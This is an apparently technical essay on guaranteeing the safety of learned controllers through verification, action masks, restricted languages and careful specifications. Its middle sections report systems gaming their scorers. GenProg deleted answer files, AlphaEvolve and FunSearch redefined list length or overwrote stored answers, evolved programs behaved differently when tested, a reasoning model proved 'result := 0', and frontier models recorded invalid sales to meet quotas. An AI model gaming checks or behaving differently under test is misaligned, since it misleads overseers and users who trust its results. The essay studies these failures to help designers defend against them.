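*Reluplex* (2017) introduced the verification tool of that name and tested ten properties of these networks with it. One property is that the networks should never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft, called the intruder, is directly ahead. The tool proved two versions of this property, each for 42 networks. It also proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Another property, about consistent advice when the aircraft are far apart vertically, was false, and the tool ran out of time on one about unnecessary strong turns. The proofs used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the paper does not claim that they are completely certain.

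Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice. A collision depends on a whole series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that nobody had proved the networks would prevent one from every starting position. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the complete loop by working backwards from collisions:

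1. Take all the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and divide them into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the ones where they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

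If the backward search reaches the distance at which encounters normally start, the system can lead two aircraft from there into a collision. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of network runs finite. When they found a collision in the rounded system, they made the rounding finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also failed.

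Bak and Tran made the problem easy for the system by assuming that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions don't weaken the negative result, because a real system has to handle easy encounters too. They also proved the rounded system safe under tighter limits on its own aircraft's speed, but because of the same assumptions, that proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who takes five seconds to respond.

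A fixed list of five advisories can't prevent a network from giving the wrong one, or giving the right one too late. Those errors are the danger, since none of the advisories is dangerous in itself. The networks also had no mask to keep the aircraft in states from which it could still turn safely. Such a mask would need a calculation much like Bak and Tran's, with every possible intruder manoeuvre and pilot delay included. There may be positions from which no sequence of the five advisories would keep the aircraft safe, and the designer would then need to add another action, such as a climb.

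### Strict masks and the model behind them

A safety function may reject safe actions, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. Too many such rejections can make the controller useless. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Stolz and colleagues encountered a less obvious version of the problem when they tried to describe the quadrotor's safe actions with a box. The safe combinations of its two controls fit a box so badly that the calculation often found no suitable set, even though safe actions existed.

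A more exact mask takes more computing power. Krasowski and colleagues report that one general method for calculating safe sets becomes impractical with more than four state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. Designers of larger systems therefore have to use a rougher approximation, which usually also blocks some safe actions.

In the braking example, the designer makes this trade-off by choosing a single number, the deceleration that the mask assumes. With 15 metres to the wall, assuming 5 m/s² gives a speed limit of 12.2 m/s. Assuming 2.5 m/s² to allow for a slippery road lowers the limit to 8.7 m/s, and the car then drives slowly in dry weather too. If the designer assumes 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, a car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop. The mask may let it get as close as 10 metres before braking, because every action up to that point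 is safe under the assumed deceleration, and the car then hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

A mask therefore needs a model that covers everything relevant the real system might do, and sensors whose errors stay within known bounds. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method that checks the model during operation with a second monitor, which compares each observed change of state with what the model allows. In the car, such a monitor would detect the weak braking after the first step or two. Switching to a failsafe that brakes as hard as possible would then change nothing, because the car is already braking that hard. The monitor helps only if it detects the wet road while the car still has at least 12.5 metres left.

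## How harmful behaviour survives inside the allowed space

A grammar or mask limits which controllers training can return, but training still chooses among them by the same score. If the designer's rules exclude the highest-scoring program, training returns the next best one, which may get its score in a way the designer would also have excluded.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose the tank's water comes from a well that can supply 6,000 litres a day, and pumping more than that lets in salt water. None of the 27 programs with b = 0 can overflow the tank or pump more than 10 litres in a minute. In a heat wave, the town draws 8 litres a minute, day and night. The highest-scoring programs now all have a = 10, because with a = 5 the tank runs empty. They pump 11,520 litres a day to replace what the town uses, and pass the well's limit after about twelve and a half hours.

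No single minute of pumping breaks the rule. An order for 10 litres does harm only if the day's earlier orders have already used up the supply, and the program keeps no record of those orders. The grammar alone can't prevent this without defeating the tank's purpose. Even a pump that adds only 5 litres a minute delivers 7,200 litres if it runs all day, so the only programs that always stay within the limit are the nine that never pump.

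The remedy is to state the property over the whole run and give the mask the memory it needs. If "used" is the total pumped since midnight, the mask permits an order a only when

used + a ≤ 6,000

The controller can always order 0 litres, so the mask always leaves it a permitted action, and the day's total never exceeds 6,000 litres. The town may run short of water on a hot afternoon, but the well stays fresh whichever program training produces. Other properties need different records, such as whether one action has happened before another is allowed, or how often a motor has started. Each record makes verification harder. With pump settings in steps of 5 litres, "used" has 1,201 possible values, so a checker that lists every state may have to examine up to 1,201 times as many.

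The designer also has to know which combinations to rule out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from machine learning, including one from the physicist Mario Krenn. In 2014, Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from a list of standard laboratory parts. It had two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons with three matching states. Krenn assumed that the photons could share at most 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, but the program found an arrangement with ten. In that arrangement, all the photons come from either the first crystal or the second, and their source becomes one more property that can link them. The discovery was welcome and used only permitted parts, but a safety limit calculated from the parts list in the same way would have been wrong.

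### High scores by unintended routes

The score in the well example left out something that mattered, but a score can also reward the wrong behaviour directly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent trained on those points found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

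Simple arithmetic explains the result. If finishing earns F points once, and a loop of k steps earns r points each time, looping earns more in any run longer than

k·F / r steps

In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents that earned reward for damaging enemy shields let the shields recover and then damaged them again. If the agents lost the same number of points whenever a shield recovered, each cycle would earn them nothing.

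In other StarCraft experiments the reward was sound, but the agents moved out of the area where the learned controllers controlled them. The game's built-in controller then took over their units and won the battles. Moving was a permitted action, and the limits on the learned controllers did not apply to the built-in one. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in controller no longer took over.

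Programs that write or repair other programs have produced many such cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes several from automatic program repair. GenProg evolves patches for faulty code and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When researchers limited each program's processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

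Limits on actions do remove some exploits. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a ship. Some applied so much force that the number representing it in the simulator overflowed to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Capping the braking force well below the overflow point would have excluded those controllers. A learned controller for the plasma in a fusion reactor worked well but used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. Its developers removed those coils from the action set and retrained it, and the new controller succeeded without them. Both limits are easy to write once someone has seen the problem.

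### Keeping programs away from the scorer

The danger of letting programs access their own scorer has been known since the early 1980s. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and rated their worth. One new rule, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. The rules could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he moved a small part of the code to a protected level that they could not modify.

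That separation stops a program from editing its rating or deleting the answers, but the rating can still be wrong. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite Python programs, also has an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it. One reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." In Python, a custom list can define how its length is calculated. A scorer that checks the length runs that code, so the program can return a false length without changing the scorer.

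Fixed types would prevent this. If the language has only one kind of list, with a built-in length, a program can't define another. FunSearch, the program-writing system that solved the sparse maze, produced similar cases in mathematical work. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that it returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and that it found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it. Novikov thought searching over executable code was probably more open to such exploits than searching over "more restricted classes of objects", which supports using a small language.

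Types and separation stop different exploits, and some cases need a better test or limit:

| Exploit | Do fixed types stop it? | Does a protected scorer stop it? | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that redefines its length | Yes | No | Convert the output to plain data before scoring |
| Complex numbers in place of ordinary ones | Yes | No | Reject outputs of the wrong kind |
| Deleted answer files | No | Yes | Count a missing file as a failure |
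| Empty list counted as sorted | No | No | Require the same items as the input |
| Endless sleep | No | No | Limit elapsed time |
| Circling for points | No | No | Pay for each target once |

Bäuerle and colleagues' system also had a language model check each experiment for known loopholes before it started. The check caught many common loopholes, but others still appeared during the runs. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually worked in every program-repair case. The delay matters for safety because a designer can't repair a physical system after its first serious accident as easily as a sorting program.

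A program can also score well by behaving differently during a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so a mutant had a fair chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying rates in the main environment, along each line of descent, and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The limit then applied to the programs' whole history, so passing one test could not hide faster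 copying elsewhere.

### Better searches find more exploits

A loophole can stay hidden for years because no search has reached it. Dharna and colleagues describe one in the dungeon game NetHack, where the task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods often failed. A newer one, with the same permitted actions, used a language model's judgement of progress as an extra reward and succeeded in 40% of attempts. Its agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. While the character hallucinates, monsters take on random appearances, and the task counted as complete when a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle. The researchers suspected that better exploration had exposed the loophole.

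More training has a similar effect on language models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended, such as recording invalid sales to meet a quota. Every frontier model they tested did so in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of this behaviour rose by 32% to 170%. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the weaker models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Telling a model not to use a particular loophole reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

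A mask on the well protects it equally from strong and weak learners, but a scoring rule that only discourages overpumping may fail when a better search finds a program that gains more from overpumping.

### When a proof checker gives the score

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, tested whether programs can exploit a score based on mathematical proof. The tasks used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task came with a contract, which states what the program may assume about its inputs (the precondition) and what must be true of its result (the postcondition). A language model wrote the program and earned 1 point if the verifier proved that it met the contract, 0.1 if the program only compiled, and nothing otherwise. The model also earned nothing if it changed the contract or used a command that switches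 verification off.

Tan trained the model on 618 tasks. On 265 others, its average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then examined the programs for five of these tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's whole program was

```
result := 0;
```

The proof is valid, but the program doesn't solve the puzzle. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its contract contained a helper function that calculated the area, a·b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the program's result to equal the function's value. The model returned that value and earned full reward.

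The farm program gives the right answer, so the exploit harms only the training, where the model earns its reward without working anything out. The cowbell program would harm a user who took the proof as evidence that the answer was right. It resembles the tank programs that avoid overflow by never pumping.

Restricting the language helps little in either case, and the contract itself has to be more detailed. Dafny lets an author mark a helper as "ghost", so that proofs can refer to it but the finished program cannot call it. That would block the call in the farm task, but the model could still copy the formula. No restriction on programs can remove the cowbell exploit without also banning zero as an answer, which some inputs may require.

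Tan therefore had a second language model rate Dafny tasks for how faithful their contracts were, how much of the solution they gave away and how hard they were. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed, including only 196 of the 677 from the original source, although some of the rejected tasks may have been too easy. In a new training run on the filtered set, the reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filtered tasks were harder and used a different answer format, so the drop from the first run doesn't measure how much of the earlier score came from exploits, and five examples are too few to measure it either. The drop does show that the first result was a poor guide to the model's ability to write verified programs. The filter also let through contracts that gave away a little of the solution, because Tan wanted to allow for realistic mistakes.

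### Languages that can do more than intended

A designer may also misjudge what the language can express. A set of rules is Turing complete if it can be used to build a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. *Turing Completeness and Sid Meier's Civilization* (2021) applies this definition to a strategy game whose designers were not trying to build a computer. Conway's Game of Life is also Turing complete, although its rules only determine whether squares on a grid live or die based on how many of their neighbours are alive. So is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row takes its next value from itself and its two neighbours. *Turing Patterns with Turing Machines* (2012) notes that universal computation requires minimal ingredients.

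They can enter a controller language without anyone noticing. Suppose a robot moves along an endless row of squares. Its language has no loops, variables or arithmetic, only rules of this form:

```
in mode q, on a square showing s:
    write s', move one square left or right, switch to mode q'
```

Inala and colleagues used state machines built on modes for parking, and Karel can already put down and pick up markers. A finite list of harmless-looking rules over modes and markers defines a Turing machine, with the row of squares as its tape and the loop supplied by running the controller again at every step. By the argument behind Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then determine, for every program in this language, whether the robot will ever enter a particular mode.

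A real row of squares is finite, so the question is decidable in principle, because a checker could list every possible arrangement. This is practical only for short rows, since 300 squares, each marked or unmarked, have about 2 × 10^90 arrangements. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) points out that it is often not obvious whether a system is Turing complete. One hint it gives is that predicting the system's state after n steps seems to require running all n.

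Universality makes it harder to prove things about the program, but it doesn't weaken a limit enforced outside the program. If a mask blocks every move across a fence, the robot stays inside the fence, whatever its rules compute, because the mask checks only the next move. A designer who needs an expressive language can therefore still guarantee simple physical limits, but may lose guarantees about what the program eventually does.

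### The weakest language that is enough

Computer security researchers make a related argument, called language-theoretic security or LangSec. They treat every file format or network message as a language, and the software that reads it as a machine that the input can control. If the format is complicated, an attacker can write an input that makes the software perform computations its programmers never planned. LangSec researchers call such software a "weird machine". *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* advises designers to reduce the computational power needed to read a format by keeping the format regular or context-free. Software can recognise a regular language with a fixed amount of memory, but it also needs a stack for a context-free language, for instance to match nested brackets.

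A search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers can arrive at the same unplanned computations even without an attacker. The argument also applies when one piece of software checks a controller and another runs it. If the two interpret the same text differently, the proof doesn't apply to the program that runs. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack* explains that a computer can determine whether two regular or deterministic context-free grammars accept exactly the same texts, but that no algorithm can do so in general for any other class.

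The general rule is to use the weakest language that is sufficient for the job. C2 Wiki's *Principle Of Least Power* credits a version of this rule to Tim Berners-Lee and quotes a programming textbook that recommends "the least expressive model that results in a natural program". The requirement that the program be natural limits the rule, since a language that is too weak makes programs long and awkward. For a learned controller, a sufficient language must contain a good program that the search can find. For example, a language without a queue would have ruled out the method that solved the sparse maze.

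Loops are often the easiest part of a language to restrict. A loop that may repeat at most 100 times always ends, provided each pass does. If the language has no other way to repeat, such as a function that calls itself, every program in it finishes, so the undecidable questions that come with endless calculations don't arise, at least for a single run of the program. But ten such loops, one inside another, can still take 10^20 steps, which is about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second, so the designer should also limit the total number of steps. Limiting loops also doesn't stop GenProg's sleeping programs, which wait without looping, or a harmful cycle between the controller and its surroundings, as in the lagoon.

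Physical parts can also do more than a designer expects, even when the list of allowed parts is short. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to connect transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was a circuit that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second, and they deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver. It used the board's copper tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the received signal looked stable over that time. Banning more components would not have helped much, because the aerial was part of the board. Running the circuit away from other computers would have immediately shown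 that it wasn't generating the signal itself.

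## Which errors the designer can introduce

A guarantee by construction covers every program that training could return, so one mistake by the designer can undermine the guarantee for all of them. For a learned controller, the trusted base has six main parts: the sensors, the primitives, the grammar, the environment model, the specification and the tool that checks the proof. People choose or build all six, and errors in different parts can have very different effects.

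### The tank with an old reading

Suppose the gauge on the 100-litre tank shows the level as it was one minute ago. The designer doesn't know this and relies on the proof for the 27 programs with b = 0. Training returns the one with c = 90 and a = 10, and nobody draws water:

| Minute | True level | Reading | Litres added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9 | 69.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 79.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 89.9 | 10 |
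| 3 | 109.9 | 99.9 | 0 |

The program stops a minute too late, after pumping almost 110 litres into the tank. If the reading is k minutes old, the pump can still be running when the true level is just below c + k·a, so the level can approach

c + (k + 1)·a

A program is safe only if this is at most 100. When the reading is one minute old, the condition is the same as for the pump that responds a minute late, and again only the program with c = 90 and a = 10 violates it. A delay of two minutes makes three of the 27 programs unsafe, and a delay of five minutes makes seven unsafe.

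Errors in the other parts of the trusted base have different effects:

| Part | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | "Add 10" delivers 12 litres | The program with c = 90 and a = 10 can overflow by almost 2 litres |
| Grammar, too large | b may be 5 | The proof fails |
| Grammar, too small | c can't exceed 40 | Every program is safe, but none can fill an empty tank to 50 litres |
| Environment model | Rain falls into the tank | All 27 programs overflow if nobody draws water |
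| Specification | Someone enters the capacity as 110 litres | The proof allows a level that floods the floor |
| Checking tool | It accepts a false proof | Any program may pass |

Errors in the grammar are the easiest to notice, because they lead to either a failed proof or a controller that performs badly. This assumes that some software rejects every program outside the grammar. The other errors in the table give no such warning. For example, if a proof assumes the wrong rainfall, the designer can't tell from the proof itself.

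Some errors only make a controller too cautious. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes such an error in the action vocabulary of a system that checks each command against a tree of permitted capabilities. One part of the software used the name "compute.exec" for a capability, but the tree contained only "compute.code.execute", so the system refused a command that its specification allowed. Each part worked correctly alone, and random testing exposed the mismatch only on the 188th generated test. If the tree had listed forbidden commands instead, the same missing name could have let a dangerous command through.

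### A steel mill that stopped rolling

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for a simulated hot-rolling mill, which thins a steel slab by passing it between rollers several times. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The score is higher for fewer passes and for the right grain size and temperature in the finished steel. After each attempt, the model saw detailed results from eight test jobs and revised its program. The best program averaged 55.5 on those jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

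They then audited 174 of the language model's controllers with the solver Z3, which proved that none of them ever rolls the slab thinner than its target, exceeds the limit on the reduction per pass, or requests a negative reduction. An action mask already enforces these limits, and the proofs rely on it, so the perfect result is due more to the mask than to the language model's programming.

Siboni and colleagues then tried 42 jobs outside the range used in the search, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The best controller failed to finish five of them. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm but got stuck at 5.400015 mm. Its finishing rule removes all the remaining thickness at once if the mask permits a reduction that large. The remaining thickness was 3.400015 mm, but the mask works in steps of 0.1 mm and allowed at most 3.4 mm, so the rule did not apply. Another rule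 then chose a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same, and the controller repeated the choice until it ran out of passes.

The audit had 11 specifications, and none required progress. One more would have caught the fault: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must reduce the slab by at least 1 mm. The hand-written controller finished 40 of the 42 jobs.

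The specifications also left out force and torque. Over 81 more ordinary jobs, the best controller exceeded the mill's limits 13 times and the hand-written one four times. The reward penalised such passes but didn't forbid them. Proving that they never happen would need a model of how hot steel resists the rollers, whereas the three proved properties need only arithmetic on thicknesses.

The checking tool had errors too. One specification, about sensible behaviour rather than safety, required the controller to reduce a thicker slab by at least as much as a thinner one. To check this, the tool translated each Python program into formulas for the Z3 solver. When it couldn't translate a line that changed a variable, it kept the variable's old value. It therefore treated the best controller as if it always requested a reduction of zero, which trivially meets the specification. Because of this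 error, the tool wrongly proved the specification for 63 controllers.

With a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm per pass, the best controller removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. In the second case it narrowly fails to trigger its finishing rule, as it did in the stall, so the false proof hid a symptom of the same fault. Random tests on 207 inputs also missed this symptom. For another property, the tool compared a formula with itself and "proved" all 174 controllers correct, while the repaired version could prove only 98. Other defects made 22 safe controllers look unsafe. The three safety proofs still held for all 174 controllers after the repairs.

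Siboni and colleagues recommend running several controllers in the simulator for each new job and using the one that does best. A group of four controllers, including some from the same search as the one that stalled, finished 41 of the 42 jobs. Choosing a controller this way makes a stall less likely, but it also requires trusting the simulator.

### Where verified systems fail

Verified software has had such problems for longer than learned controllers have. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each had a computer-checked proof that its servers follow a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16:

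| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool accepts incorrect programs if a signal interrupts it |
| Specifications | 2 | A check on a client program is always true |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code, or shim layer, links the proved part to the network and the disk. In one system, it erased the old backup before writing the new one. In another, it relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data. A learned controller also needs connecting code to turn an electrical signal into the number that the program calls "level" and "add 10" into ten litres of water.

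The absence of protocol bugs in the three verified systems is good evidence that verification works, because Fonseca and colleagues found many such bugs in the records of mature unverified systems. The verified systems each contained between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, but the interface components where the bugs lay typically had only a few hundred. The researchers therefore built a testing toolkit for those components, which can automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

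Researchers tested one system's specification by changing seven lines of the program to switch off the code that discards repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once. The developers replied that they knew about this gap and did not regard the requirement as part of the property they were proving, but a user who expected it would still have been wrong to rely on the proof.

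An engineer can apply the same method to the tank by changing b from 0 to 5 and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification, the model or the tool contains an error.

### Checking the checker

When a solver finds a possible accident, an engineer can check it by simulation, but a report that no accident is possible gives the engineer no specific case to simulate. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found defects in five solvers. Four of them, including Z3, could report that a set of conditions had no solution when it had one. If those conditions described an accident, a designer would take the report as proof of safety.

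One remedy is to make the solver write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program can check. Suppose the conditions for an accident concern two statements, x and y, each either true or false:

```
1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
```

The certificate has two steps. The first is that x must be true, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require y to be false. The second is that no solution exists, because if x is true, conditions 3 and 4 together require y to be both true and false. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search, which keeps it simple enough for engineers to prove correct.

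Philipp used AI agents to write such checkers and their proofs, then certified all 3,726 solver queries behind the verification of 20 software packages, including the checkers. Even so, an error in the last few lines of a program can make its result wrong. In one test, Philipp swapped a checker's commands for reporting success and failure. The altered checker still passed its own verification and printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the reporting step.

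A trust manifest lists everything the proof still takes for granted, including the core of a proof assistant, the compilers, the code that reads input files and the human review of the specifications. Software stops the agents from changing a specification after review, but Philipp warns that this also protects wrong specifications.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an error in a specification for FrodoKEM, an encryption method. The specification required the program to pack two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the method. Every proof succeeded, and the error appeared only when the larger versions failed tests with known correct answers. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 faulty reference specifications in a benchmark of verified programs. One was meant to define the median of a list, but for lists of even length it defined the midpoint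 between the smallest and largest values. For the list 1, 2, 3, 100 it required 50.5 instead of 2.5, so a correct program would have failed.

### When a language model writes the specification

Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers use language models to translate ordinary language into them. One common choice is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which one file describes the possible actions and another gives the starting state and the goal. A separate program, the planner, then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the translation leaves out part of the goal, the planner can produce a valid plan that doesn't do everything the user wanted.

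In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models write PDDL files that describe the wrong problem. They wrote an algorithm that determines whether two files describe the same problem, even if they state it differently. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right one. The best model they trained for the task described the right problem in 34.2% of its files. A test that checked only whether a planner could find a plan would have accepted most of GPT-4o's wrong files.

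*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites these two figures when it calls specification the bottleneck in verifying agents, but the figures describe models from 2024. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave newer models about 60 problems per test from the same benchmark and allowed up to two repairs. GPT-5.5 got 93% right without a worked example and 98% with one. Opus 4.7 got every problem right in both tests. The older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 27% and 42% under the same conditions, so most of the improvement came from the models.

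On harder tasks, which involve time and quantities, the two stronger models reproduced the reference file only 7% to 25% of the time, though a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly. Automatic review doesn't yet settle whether such a file is correct. Rosa and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts on 24 translations with their own and found that they agreed on 13. The model had accepted three of the seven translations they judged unfaithful.

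The chance that a specification contains an error also grows with the number of requirements. If a model translates each requirement correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, a specification with ten requirements is entirely correct about 82% of the time.

### Abstaining when the meaning is unclear

In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) present a method that translates each instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They accept that some translations will be wrong and try to limit how often these lead to a wrong controller. They test the method on a vehicle that moves between coloured regions on a map.

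Consider the instruction "go to blue, then yellow". It could mean that the vehicle must visit yellow at some point after blue, or that it must also stay out of yellow until it has reached blue. A controller that meets both requirements is correct under either reading. NL2RCtrl uses this idea as follows:

1. Ask a language model to translate the instruction ten times.
2. Discard invalid formulas, group the ones that mean the same thing, and rank the groups by size.
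3. Combine the k largest groups into one specification that requires all of them.
4. Build a controller that provably meets the combined specification. If this fails, abstain.

A larger k makes the specification stricter, which makes a wrong controller less likely but can also make the task impossible. To choose k, Bayat and Jungers use n instructions whose correct formulas they already have. An instruction counts as a loss if the method issues a controller and the combined specification doesn't guarantee the intended one. Abstaining costs nothing. They pick the smallest k for which

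(L(k) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where L(k) is the total loss and α is the highest acceptable risk. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next instruction is a loss. With n = 300 and α = 0.15, L(k) can be at most 44.15, which need not be a whole number because the method averages over different wordings of the same requirement. If no k qualifies, the method always abstains.

Because the loss can never rise as k grows, a general theorem then limits the probability of issuing a controller that violates the intended requirement to α. The theorem assumes that new instructions come from the same source as the 300, and that the step that builds controllers makes no mistakes. On 826 further specifications, the results were:

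| Method | Wrong specification and controller issued | Controller issued |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, no limit | 22.68% | 88.54% |
| α = 0.25 | 22.89% | 89.54% |
| α = 0.20 | 16.40% | 86.33% |
| α = 0.15 | 13.49% | 84.55% |
| α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

The limit applies to all instructions, including those where the method abstains. At α = 0.15, about 16% of the controllers the method issued came from a specification that didn't guarantee the intended requirement. Some of these controllers may still behave correctly by chance.

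At α = 0.10 the method never issues a controller, because in this test repeating the question stopped improving the result too soon. When Bayat and Jungers combined all ten translations, the result guaranteed the intended requirement for only 82% of the instructions. The translations contradicted each other for less than 1% of the instructions. For the remaining 17% or so, none of the ten was strict enough, so combining them couldn't recover the missing requirement.

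This kind of guarantee is much weaker than the tank's, but it covers an error that ordinary proofs don't cover. It also depends on the 300 reference formulas being correct. If the people who prepared them misunderstood the instructions, the calculated risk would be wrong.

### Does the risk only move?

All these errors support the objection that restriction only moves risk from the learner to the designer. But the objection is partly wrong even for the tank, because some of the risk comes from the gauge and pump, which a neural network would also use.

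A rough calculation separates the shared risk from the rest. Let s be the probability of an accident caused by the sensors or the pump. Let m be the probability that the grammar, model, specification or checking tool contains an error that lets an accident through, and let q be the probability that unrestricted training produces a controller that causes one even with good equipment. The total risk is then at most

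s + m with the restriction, and s + q without it

By these limits, the restriction helps if m is smaller than q. For the tank, m is clearly smaller, because unrestricted training is likely to return a program that always pumps, while m depends on a few lines of arithmetic and a short list of ways that water can get in.

The two risks also change differently with retraining. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous controller, a company that retrains 20 times has an 18% chance of getting at least one. The designer's model and specification can stay the same through all 20 runs, so retraining adds no new chance of a mistake in them. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument about software bugs. People repeatedly decide which bugs to fix under deadline pressure and will get some of those decisions wrong, whereas an organisation decides only once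 to adopt a specification that excludes a whole class of bugs. The drawback of reusing a specification is that a mistake in it affects all 20 controllers.

Moving risk from the learned controller to the designer's work is most useful when it makes errors easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues could concentrate their tests on a few hundred lines of code because the proofs had covered the rest. An engineer can time the gauge with a bucket and a stopwatch, but no comparable test covers everything a trained network might do. Writing the specification also helps, because the designer must state which parts of the system to trust.

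Reuse spreads the effort of this work across many programs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes proofs for code that many programs share. The project found no new memory-safety holes, but it did find missing safety labels, misleading documentation and a group of processor operations that returned wrong results. Every program that uses the library benefits from the corrections. But shared errors spread just as widely. A defect in Z3 could affect any proof that relies on it, and Fonseca and colleagues traced one of the bugs they found to a standard library that other verified systems also use.

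The argument for moving risk is much weaker when the trusted base is as complicated as the behaviour it replaces. For the car in rush-hour traffic, a model of the other drivers may be as hard to get right as the car's own controller. Then m could exceed q, and people may also test less because they have a proof. *After Cheap Discovery* adds that an organisation whose code fails a proof can weaken the specification until the code passes. To outsiders, this looks like ordinary engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

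A designer can often avoid the choice by proving fewer properties. In the steel mill, the thickness limits depend on a few measurements and some arithmetic, so they are worth proving. Torque and grain size depend on the physics of hot steel, and for these the simulator was more informative than the proofs. Simulation revealed both the stall and the excessive torque, although its results are only as reliable as its physics model.

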